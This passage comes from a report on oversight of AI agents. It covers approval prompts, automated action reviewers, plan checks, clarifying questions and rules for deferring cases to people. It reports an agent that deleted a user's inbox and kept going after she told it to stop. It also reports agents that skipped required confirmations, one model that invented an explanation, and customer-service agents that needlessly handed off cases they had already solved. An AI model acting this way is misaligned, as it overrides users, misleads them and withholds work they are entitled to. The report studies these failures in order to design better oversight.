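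Reading can also do harm. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 98% were more willing to grant access if the agent could only read. But 62% would never let an agent see sensitive data, and only 23% would never let it delete anything. This may be partly because a backup can restore a deleted file, but nobody can take back a secret once it has reached another company's computers.

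An agent that stopped only before irreversible actions would rarely stop. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. A language model made that estimate. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version, so the share may be higher for an assistant that mostly sends messages and buys things.

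After deciding where the agent must stop, a designer needs a way to enforce it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. A model may fail to follow instructions given in the conversation. Even Operator, which OpenAI had designed to ask before consequential actions, did so in only 92% of the test cases that called for it. For payments and deletions, it is safer to have a separate program between the agent and the service block each action until the user approves it.

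### How people answer approval prompts

A permission prompt protects the user only if she reads it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approved 97% of the agent's permission prompts. This rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, and someone who read every prompt closely would also have approved nearly all of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, so they were evidently willing to say no. But a person can reject a plan because she prefers another approach, which is seldom a reason to refuse a single command.

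Anthropic's stronger evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did not run it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode, a program that uses a language model to review actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

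| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the tester and the program to approve each command would have stopped 943 of them, only six more than the program stopped alone.

The testers also did worse later in their sessions, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The program's rate did not change with session length.

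The testers worked in an artificial workspace with none of their own files at risk, and they might have looked harder at a command that threatened their own project. Each tester saw only one planted prompt, so the results don't measure how often the same person would miss a dangerous command over months of use. Clearly dangerous commands may also be the easiest for a program to recognise. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The gap of 75 percentage points probably reflects a real difference, but the exact rates may not hold for a person approving payments from her own bank account.

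Other evidence also suggests people pay little attention to these prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 users of AI agents said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss the prompts. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read prompts carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. Judging by Anthropic's testers, some of those who reported reading carefully probably overestimate how carefully they read.

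Reading carefully may not help if the approval prompt is uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents that work on people's files. The way users reviewed actions contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not what the command would do. For example, a request to run a program's set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. A prompt that said "Delete 340 photos from the shared album" would be much more informative than one that showed only the command.

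Too many prompts can also protect a user less than a few would. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. An "Always Allow" button can have the same effect if it covers everything a tool can do. The design tested in *Options, Not Clicks* limited each such permission to a stated boundary, such as one folder.

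### Everyday actions and rules set in advance

Most of this evidence concerns programmers, but Yan tested 113 people who do not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a language model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the participant. A third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things.

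| | Approved every action | Language model decided what to ask | Set rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of the seven unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| When asked, allowed the assistant to read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| When asked, allowed it to buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| When asked, allowed it to delete an old timesheet permanently | 35% | 36% | 59% |

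The people who set their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when the prompt came. Those who had chosen "never" saw no prompts, so part of the difference in the lower rows could come from who was left to answer. But the difference remains when everyone is counted. The assistant read private messages for 19 of the 35 people in the third group and for 12 of the 34 in the first. Yan's experiment does not explain why. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt already protected.

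The results suggest that "ask" protects people less than it appears to, although approving an unrequested action was not always a mistake. Some people may have been glad of the lounge pass, and nobody's real money or messages were at risk. Every attempt to read private data in the scripted day was unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with the task, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

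People in Yan's first group refused 60% of the unrequested actions, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, and each prompt described the action's effect in plain language. Designers can control both the number of prompts and their wording.

### When software reviews the actions

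If people approve almost everything, software could answer most of the prompts for them. Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions much as the table for the personal assistant does. The agent can search and read files without a review. It can also edit files inside the project, because programmers can restore earlier versions. A separate language model reviews all other actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve something. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps for subscribers to three of its plans.

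OpenAI has a similar system called Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from within the company in April. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can change only certain files and cannot reach the internet. It needs approval for any action outside the sandbox.

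| What happened | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| Codex stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval | 9,280 |
| Auto-review approved an action outside it | 713 |
| Auto-review refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Auto-review refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |
| Total | 10,000 |

The user would have received 720 prompts under the older arrangement, but received three with Auto-review. OpenAI calls this snapshot illustrative, and the proportions depend on the work and on how the sandbox is set up. The counts show how much less often the agent interrupted people, but not whether the 713 approvals were right. In a separate test, Auto-review allowed 99% of a sample of actions that users had approved. Since users approve nearly everything, this mainly shows that Auto-review rarely blocks actions they would allow.

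A user knows what she meant by her request, but software that answers in her place has to infer it. In an earlier test, Anthropic gave auto mode 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone further than its users wanted, and it let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the program had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it took a request to "clean up" a proposed change to some code as consent to overwrite the project's shared history, a mistake the user could have corrected at once if asked. The permission ledger in Tang and colleagues' model is meant to prevent this kind of inference.

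The user also loses certainty, because a language model's judgment doesn't hold every time, as a simple rule against paying without approval does when ordinary software enforces it. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee. Designers can combine fixed rules with a model's judgment. Auto mode, for example, never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, so a user who wants to take one of them must do it herself or leave auto mode.

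Prompts also keep people informed about the agent's work. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said of seeing only the final result, "I find it hard to understand what it did". Unless she looks at a readable log, a user who sees three prompts in 10,000 actions may not learn until the end that the agent has spent an hour on an approach she would have rejected.

These losses matter little for someone who approves everything by reflex, but Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The case for asking rarely is that people have limited attention, and three prompts about doubtful actions use it better than 720 about mostly harmless ones. People would plausibly read those three more carefully, but neither company's figures measure this.

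### Approving a plan instead of each step

A designer can also reduce the number of prompts by asking the user once to approve the whole plan. A plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve, which a single command often does not, and it is easy to change because the work has not begun. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that plan approvals give users some of the richest information of any kind of approval. Most prompts in current products show only a one-line command. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, but it does not show whether they reject the right ones.

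*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge an assistant's plans. In the study, 248 people used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. About half could edit the plan before the assistant began. Among both those who could edit the plan and those who could not, about half could correct the assistant's steps along the way. In the three riskier tasks, the plans looked plausible but contained flaws, and most people trusted them anyway. On a 0-to-1 measure of how well trust matched a plan's quality, the four groups scored between 0.03 and 0.27 for the flawed plans and between 0.75 and 0.97 for the sound ones.

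Editing raised the worst plan's average quality from 2.0 to about 2.4 on a five-point scale. But people also edited the three sound plans, and their average quality fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Those who could edit also reported more mental effort and frustration.

In one task, the plan was sound but the assistant often chose the wrong itinerary when carrying it out. It got the right result for 3% to 6% of the participants who could not intervene during the steps, and for 22% to 23% of those who could. Reviewing the plan could not have prevented this mistake. The researchers had invented the tasks, and people planning their own day would know better what a good plan looks like. But they could still approve a sensible plan and find that the agent had emailed the wrong colleague.

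A compromise is to check the work at a few points along the way. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the placing of these checks as a problem of saving time. A check halfway through a task always takes some time. It pays off when the agent has already made a mistake, because otherwise the agent would build the second half on the mistake and have to redo it. Leaving aside the time needed to locate the mistake, a halfway check is worthwhile if

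time for the check < chance of a mistake in the first half × time to redo the second half

In one of the tasks studied, an agent filled a shopping cart in eight steps. Each step took 20 seconds to redo and succeeded 87.5% of the time. The chance of a mistake in the first four steps was therefore 1 − 0.875⁴, or 41%. Catching that mistake halfway avoids redoing the last four steps, which would take 80 seconds. A halfway check therefore saves 33 seconds on average and is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, the check would save only about 3 seconds, so more reliable agents need fewer checks of this kind. The full model also includes the time spent finding mistakes, and it works backwards from the end of the task to place every check.

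Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents as they shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with checks along the way, compared with 265 when people checked only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the extra checks. The checks cut task time by about 29% when the agent made a mistake early and by 2% when the mistake came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Six of the seven tasks that each person supervised contained a mistake, so the experiment favoured checking. It also counted only time. Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

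These results support asking about the plan first and then stopping only for actions that are hard to undo. If the agent proposes to move the budget meeting to four o'clock and shows the message with its list of recipients, the woman's approval can cover sending it, and she should not have to approve it again. But if four o'clock turns out to be taken and the agent wants to move a second meeting, it has left the plan and should stop. It should also stop before making a payment if the plan did not name the seller and the amount.

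When a user says no, Salerno and colleagues recommend that the agent distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the woman rejects an email to her colleagues, she may dislike the wording or may not want them involved at all. An agent that cannot tell which she meant might send the same request through the office chat. Salerno and colleagues also caution against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. Yan's safer suggestion is that after the user approves several messages to the same person, the agent could propose a standing rule for that person alone and let the user decide.

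### Asking what the user meant

The other reason to stop is that the agent doesn't know what the user wants. Anthropic studied how often this happens in Claude Code, using 500,000 completed stretches of work and 500,000 cases where a person interrupted the agent. The table shows the most common reasons for each.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
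| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
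| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they had asked for | 5% |

In almost half of its stops, the agent asked what the user wanted, either by offering a choice between approaches or by clarifying a vague request. It sought approval in only 11%. People most often interrupted the agent to supply information it lacked, which suggests that it should sometimes have asked sooner.

As people gained experience with the agent, they more often let it act without approval, but they also interrupted it more. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% of the agent's turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step. They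 may also be attempting harder tasks, which need more guidance. The figures do not show whether the interruptions caught the actions that users would have refused if they had read each approval prompt carefully.

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted it more often on harder tasks, though interruptions rose more slowly than questions. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, so more depends on the agent recognising when to ask on difficult work. The increase in questions is a good sign, but Anthropic acknowledges that some may have been unnecessary or badly timed. Anthropic's own model classified the reasons for stopping and the difficulty of the tasks, and the Claude Code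 data come mostly from programming.

Experiments can test this more directly by deliberately leaving information out of an instruction. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) introduces an incomplete version of a standard set of programming tasks. To do well, an agent has to notice what is missing, ask about it and use the answer. The models had difficulty telling complete instructions from incomplete ones. An agent that cannot tell them apart will ask needless questions about clear requests and guess at unclear ones. When Zhang and colleagues tested limits on the number of questions, they found that asking even one can be better than guessing, but an agent has to find the question that matters.

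The agent also has to ask something the user can answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examines this with an agent that questions a simulated user before writing code. The experiment separates how much a missing piece of information affects the result from whether the user can supply it. A user can say which appointment matters more to her, but probably not which of two calendar formats her colleague's software accepts, so the agent should look up the format itself.

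Agents can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts agents' responses to vague research requests into three kinds: asking, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of noticing the vagueness. Stating an assumption works well when the result is easy to change. The agent can draft a reply to the woman's colleague and write above it, "I assumed you want to keep the dentist." She can correct a wrong guess in a few seconds, but the agent should ask before sending the reply. OpenAI (2025) similarly tells its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate.

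Some gaps in a request are harder to notice than others. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks in which the goal, the context or a constraint is ambiguous or missing. "Sort out Thursday" has an ambiguous goal, and most people would see that the agent should ask what it means. "Move the budget meeting to Friday" sounds complete, but the user may have forgotten to mention that she leaves at noon on Fridays. An agent can check her calendar before it starts and ask her about any conflict it finds.

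## Deciding which cases to pass to a person

A user can tell an agent which appointment she would rather keep, but she cannot answer every question that holds up a task. The customer whose washing machine broke down a week after its warranty ended knows when she bought it, but the company decides whether she gets a free repair. Its agent has to work out whether to answer her or pass her request to a human representative.

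### Reasons for passing a case on

Designers use six main triggers. Some they can write as rules, and for others the system has to estimate something.

| Trigger | Example | How the system detects it |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a person | "Let me talk to someone" | Rule, once the agent recognises the request |
| A policy requires a person | A refund above a set amount | Rule |
| The agent lacks authority | Only staff can unlock a customer's SIM card | Rule, based on a list of permitted actions |
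| The agent is stuck | It has tried the same search three times | Rule, with limits that the designer has to guess |
| The agent's confidence is low | The warranty terms are ambiguous | Estimate |
| The stakes are high | A mistake could leave a family without heating | Rule for known types of case, otherwise an estimate |

A rule works well when it depends on facts the software already holds. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for recording work that people and agents share, gives the example of an agent that proposes a credit for an unhappy customer. The amount exceeds a limit, so the agent asks for a human review. The reviewer changes the amount, which then exceeds a second limit and brings in another reviewer. As with permission to act, the agent's confidence does not affect either step.

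Shahid and colleagues also want systems to record "I should not decide this" separately from a timeout, a failure or a low-confidence answer. The distinction helps a company decide what to fix. An engineer should look into frequent timeouts, but many handoffs for lack of authority may mean the agent's spending limit is too low.

Rules for detecting a stuck agent are easy to write but have little evidence behind them. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) proposes a second program that watches the agent and calls in a person when the agent repeats the same call, takes unusually long, or faces a complex or high-stakes task. The monitored agent succeeded in 84% of 517 runs, compared with 76% of 512 runs without monitoring. But the program handed over to a person only three times, and only one of those runs counted as a success, so handoffs can't explain the improvement. The average run lasted about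 a ten-thousandth of a second, which is too short for a language model to reply, so the test probably used a simulated agent.

Some companies treat a customer's frustration as another sign that the agent is stuck. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, where an algorithm escalated chats to human workers when it detected frustration or scepticism. After these escalations, workers were much less able to restore service quality. When workers stepped in before the algorithm did, they could resolve the customer's problem and undo part of the emotional damage. These workers may have picked chats that were easier to fix, so the comparison doesn't prove that acting earlier caused the better results. Still, a designer who relies on frustration as the main trigger will probably bring people in late.

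### Weighing a mistake against a handoff

Low confidence is only a usable trigger if the designer says how low is too low. The expected-value rule from earlier in the report gives an answer, with the agent and a human representative as the two options. Suppose that a wrong answer costs $40, including the customer's loss and the work of putting it right. A representative's time costs $6 per case, and representatives get 5% of cases wrong. A handoff then costs

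6 + 0.05 × 40 = $8

If *p* is the probability that the agent's answer is right, keeping the case costs 40 × (1 − *p*) on average. The two are equal when *p* is 0.80, so the agent should pass on any case that it expects to get right less than 80% of the time. In general,

limit = 1 − (cost of a handoff ÷ cost of a wrong answer)

The limit moves a good deal when the circumstances change.

| Situation | Cost of a handoff | Pass the case on if *p* is below |
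|---|---|---|
| As above | $8 | 80% |
| A queue adds $4 for the wait | $12 | 70% |
| Representatives get 20% of such cases wrong | $14 | 65% |
| A wrong answer costs $400 | $26 | 93.5% |
| A wrong answer costs $5 | $6.25 | Never |

The last row shows that low confidence alone is not a reason to involve a person. If the agent is unsure which of two shades of white a customer's washing machine is, and little depends on the answer, it should give its best guess and say it is unsure.

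Letting a machine decline a case is called the reject option in pattern recognition, where the idea originated. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for using it. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in modern form. If a mistake costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*, the system should reject whenever the probability of its most likely answer is at or below 1 − *c*. In the warranty example, *c* is 8 ÷ 40, or 0.2, which gives the same limit of 80%.

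Chow also showed that a system's error rate can be calculated from the share of cases it rejects at each limit. Suppose that raising the limit from 79% to 80% makes the agent pass another 2% of all cases to a person. Each of those cases had a 20% to 21% chance of being wrong, so the agent's error rate, as a share of all cases, falls by about 0.4 percentage points. The company can work this out without checking any answers if the agent's probabilities are accurate.

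If the probabilities contain errors, a single limit for all cases is no longer the best rule. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows this and proposes a separate limit for each class, which did better in a test on remote sensing images. A customer service agent that overestimates its accuracy on warranties but not on deliveries could likewise use a higher limit for warranties.

### What a queue does to the limit

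The table's $4 charge for waiting is invented. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out what the charge should be when a language model hands cases to a limited number of human experts. Each handoff delays everyone who joins the queue behind it, so the charge has to include the expected delay to later customers as well as the current customer's wait.

In the experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. The experts clear a case in 35% of rounds. If cases never had to wait, the agent would pass on those where its confidence was below 75%. With waiting, this limit is at most 69% when the queue is empty, and it falls as the queue fills.

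This is efficient, but a customer who asks on a busy evening can get a less reliable answer from the agent, even though the same question would have reached a person on a quiet morning. The calculation applies only to cases where the company is free to choose. If a rule assigns a case to a person, it should go to one however long the queue is, especially when someone may be in danger.

### Learning how good the person is

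Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every rejection, but in practice the right penalty depends on who receives the case and how good that person is at cases of its kind. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) calls accounting for this "learning to defer". It gives the example of a model that checks for melanoma but is unreliable on a form without the usual dark pigment. A model with a reject option would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising that form, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. If the doctor knows another illness well, the model should send the doctor suspected cases of that illness even when it is fairly confident.

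If a decision-maker treats a group unfairly, passing them more of that group's cases also makes the whole system less fair. Madras and colleagues therefore train and judge the model on the combined output of model and person. When the person's expected loss is the same on every case, learning to defer reduces to the older reject option.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the optimal rule when both kinds of mistake cost the same and asking is free. The system should defer whenever

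probability that the model's best answer is right ≤ probability that the person is right

Their method can also include the cost of asking. In the warranty example, the representative is right 95% of the time, and asking costs 15% as much as a mistake (6 ÷ 40). Subtracting 15% from 95% gives the limit of 80% again.

To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag need past cases with the correct answer and the answer that a person gave. They add "defer" to the model's list of possible answers, and the model gives each entry on the list a score, with all the scores adding up to 1. For each past case, training reduces the loss

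−log(score of the correct answer) − log(score of "defer")

where the second term counts only if the person got the case right. The model is therefore always pushed towards the correct answer, and towards deferring only on cases that people handle well.

With enough data and a flexible enough model, the scores settle at values that reproduce the optimal rule. If *q* is the probability that the person is right, the score of each answer becomes its probability of being correct divided by (1 + *q*), and the score of "defer" becomes *q* ÷ (1 + *q*). If the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right and the person is right 95% of the time, that answer scores 0.70 ÷ 1.95, or 0.36, and "defer" scores 0.49, so the system defers. If the person is instead right only 60% of the time, the scores are 0.44 and 0.38, and the system answers.

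A simpler approach is to train the model first, estimate its accuracy and the person's separately, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag explain how this can go wrong when the model is too simple to learn everything. For example, there may be two groups of cases, one of which the person handles perfectly. A simple model trained to fit both groups may do poorly on each. If it learns when to defer while it is learning to answer, it can leave the first group to the person and concentrate on the second.

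Companies that use a language model through another firm's service usually can't retrain it. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) uses a two-stage version that suits them better, in which the model stays unchanged and only the deferral rule is trained on data. The paper also addresses the imbalance that arises when a few of the available people or models are the best choice for most cases, which leaves few examples in the data of when to prefer the others.

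*Fail Fast, or Ask* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) suggests adapting the people to the model instead, by choosing those who make the fewest mistakes on questions that are hard for the model. Representatives' error rate on hard cases also matters for the cost calculation, because an overall error rate of 5% includes many easy cases that the agent keeps. If representatives get 20% of the remaining cases wrong, the limit is 65%, as in the table, and an agent that uses 80% will pass on too many cases.

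People also get better and worse over time. Mou and Wynn (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most earlier methods assume a fixed level of skill, although fatigue and cognitive biases change it. Their system looks at a person's recent results before deciding whether to defer to them. In tests on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection, it adapted to changing reliability better than earlier methods did. In a call centre, however, a system like this would monitor employees' performance minute by minute, and staff might reasonably object.

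### Getting a probability from a language model

All these rules require *p*, the probability that the agent's answer is right. A language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text, which are different from *p*. Designers can estimate *p* in several ways.

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes between estimates the model gives before and after it reasons about the question, because the later one can draw on that reasoning. With an early estimate, the agent could pass a customer to a representative without making her wait for an answer it will discard, but the estimate rests on less information.

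A second way is to have the model answer the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Saketos and colleagues generated 20 answers to each question, so 17 matching answers would give a score of 85%. This multiplies the computation needed, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. On questions from medical exams, two small models from the Qwen family were right only 79% and 68% of the time when all 20 answers agreed. Below full agreement, the score was almost useless for predicting accuracy. But on one set of school maths problems, the smaller model's score was close to its true accuracy.

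The length of a model's reasoning can also help identify which cases to defer, since models tend to reason for longer when a question is hard. Zellinger and Thomson tried this on 500 of the hardest questions from a standard maths test. When the Qwen3 235B model deferred the 7.5% of questions with the longest reasoning, its error rate on the rest fell from about 3% to 1%. By a rough calculation, only about a quarter of the deferred answers were wrong, so most of the handoffs were unnecessary, but at the prices in the warranty example they would still have been worthwhile on average. Deferring by reasoning length did not help with OpenAI's o3. Zellinger and Thomson suspect that OpenAI had optimised how long the model reasons, so that length no longer reflected difficulty. These models are now old, but the result shows that a signal can work for one model and be useless for another.

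Reasoning also takes time, which matters to waiting customers. Zellinger and Thomson put a faster model in front of the slower reasoning model. The faster model could answer a question, send it to the slower model or pass it straight to a person. When it answered 60% of the questions itself, average response times fell by 23% to 38%, but the combined system became less accurate. The time saved was less than they expected, because the faster model answered the easy questions and left those that took longer.

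Finally, a designer can train a separate checker. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes one for content moderation, where a language model decides whether posts break a platform's rules. The checker predicts whether each decision is correct, and the system sends doubtful ones to human moderators. The researchers calculated the cost of a review from the moderators' time and hourly pay, and used cases they had set aside to choose how doubtful a decision must be before a moderator reviews it. Training such a checker requires past decisions that people have marked as right or wrong.

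### How well calibrated current models are

If an agent's confidence is well calibrated, nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose an agent gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 75 right, then gives another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the error is 7.5 points.

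In the warranty example, that 15-point gap makes the agent keep cases it should pass on. Its stated confidence of 90% is above the 80% limit, but it is right only 75% of the time, so keeping a case costs an average of $40 × 0.25, or $10, while a handoff costs $8. The opposite mistake can be more expensive. An agent whose stated confidence is 75% but who is right 90% of the time passes on cases at $8 each that would cost an average of $4 to keep.

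Besides having a low calibration error, a useful confidence score must be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that always states its overall accuracy. If the model is right 85% of the time and always says 85%, its calibration is perfect, but it will keep every case, including the 15% it gets wrong.

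Recent models can be badly overconfident on unfamiliar subjects. *MSQA* (2026) tested them on factual questions about particular cultures in many languages. Most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated confidence above 90%. The calibration error was 34 points for GPT-5.2, 39 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 59 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers call GPT-5.2's result reasonable by comparison, but gaps of that size would make an 80% limit meaningless. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may do better, and a company's warranty terms are easier to look up than local customs. Even so, designers should check stated confidence against real outcomes before using it.

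The problem may lie partly in how models report their confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate made it much more accurate. This requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of AI companies don't have. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that after a model was trained to be calibrated, most of its wrong answers came with low confidence, so a confidence threshold would have caught them. The model's reasoning was no less accurate after the training.

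*Act or Escalate?* (2026) describes experiments in which language models made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. Some models overestimated their accuracy and acted when they should have escalated, while others underestimated it and escalated cases they could have handled. The direction of the error depended on both the model and the subject. A company that switches to a new model therefore has to recheck its limit for escalating cases, even if the new model is better overall.

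### Learning only from the cases passed on

A company can correct a badly calibrated agent by comparing its confidence with the outcomes. If its answers are right 75% of the time when its confidence is 90%, the system can treat 90% as 75%. This requires knowing the right answer, which the company often learns only when a representative has looked at the case. If a few early successes make the system overestimate its accuracy on some kind of question, it stops passing those questions on, and the overestimate goes undetected.

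Saketos and colleagues deal with this by having their algorithm use the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far. In a run of 100,000 questions, if people have confirmed nine of the ten answers they reviewed at some confidence level, the algorithm treats the accuracy at that level as 15%. Once they have confirmed 900 of 1,000, it uses 84%. It therefore sends more cases to people at first and fewer as the evidence builds up, while still taking account of the queue.

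On the medical questions, trusting the agreement score alone led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of this algorithm. On the maths problems, where the score was more informative, trusting it worked about as well as the standard version. The best version was less cautious than the standard one, which suggests that the standard one passes more cases to people than it needs to. The experiments assumed that the experts are always right, but representatives sometimes make mistakes.

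A company can get much of the benefit more simply by reviewing a random sample of the cases the agent kept. If a representative checks 1 case in 50, the company pays an average of 12 cents per case at the prices above and gets an unbiased estimate of how often the agent is wrong when it reports high confidence.

### Agents that hand over too often

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how 20 language models behave when different kinds of people bring them the same problem. The customer service part has 132 cases, each with a written policy, a set of tools and a correct outcome. In each case, a language model played a neutral customer three times and eight other types of customer once each. One type gives up as soon as the agent refuses something, and another asks for the reason behind every outcome. The study used fixed rules to grade whether the agent made the right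 decision, looked up what it had to, and ended the conversation as the policy required.

In 41 of the cases, the agent should approve the request and close the case, although it can also reach a manager. Across the 14 models analysed in detail, 3.8% of conversations with the neutral customer ended in a handoff. With the customer who wants reasons, 31.2% did (179 of 574), and 152 of those handoffs were wrong endings under the rules.

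The agents had usually made the right decision by then. In a typical case, the company had removed a service from the customer's account by mistake, and the agent restored it. The customer then asked why it had disappeared. The record showed only that the removal was an error, so the agent replied that it could not see the cause and offered to bring in a manager. In one such case, 17 of the 20 models handed the customer over to a person after fixing the problem. The other three closed the case, but one, Gemini 3.8, added an explanation that the record did not support.

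The agents also handed over other customers who kept the conversation going, but less often: 21.1% of those who worried about side effects, 14.1% of those who wanted more options and 11.7% of those who asked several questions at once. A confidence limit on the decision would not have prevented this, because the agents were right about the decision. They treated a question they could not fully answer as a reason to hand over the whole case. It would have been better to reply that the record shows the removal was an error and gives no further detail.

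One could defend some of these handoffs. A real customer may feel entitled to know why a company cut off her service, and a manager might be able to find out. The benchmark's policy doesn't allow for this, and Deng, Li and colleagues wrote parts of it. However, a separate judge that hadn't seen the policy also rated the handoffs lower for meeting the customer's needs. The customers were simulated, and the researchers chose cases where the customer's behaviour could change the outcome, so the rate for real customers may be quite different.

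### Agents that hand over too rarely

Agents in the same benchmark also made the opposite mistake. In 34 cases, the policy requires the agent to refuse the request, take a callback number and notify a manager. When the customer said "never mind" after the refusal and left, the agents often neither took the number nor notified a manager. They completed 47.7% of these cases correctly, compared with 71.6% for the neutral customer, and the share that went wrong only at the end rose from 0.7% to 25.0%.

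Again, the agents mostly identified the right decision, but the customer's behaviour affected whether they acted on it. They passed cases to a person when the customer kept talking and lost cases when the customer gave up, although the policy gave customers who gave up a stronger claim to a person's attention. An agent could avoid some of these losses by asking for the callback number in the same message as the refusal. Better still, the software could notify the manager automatically whenever the agent records a refusal of that type, since this trigger requires no estimate.

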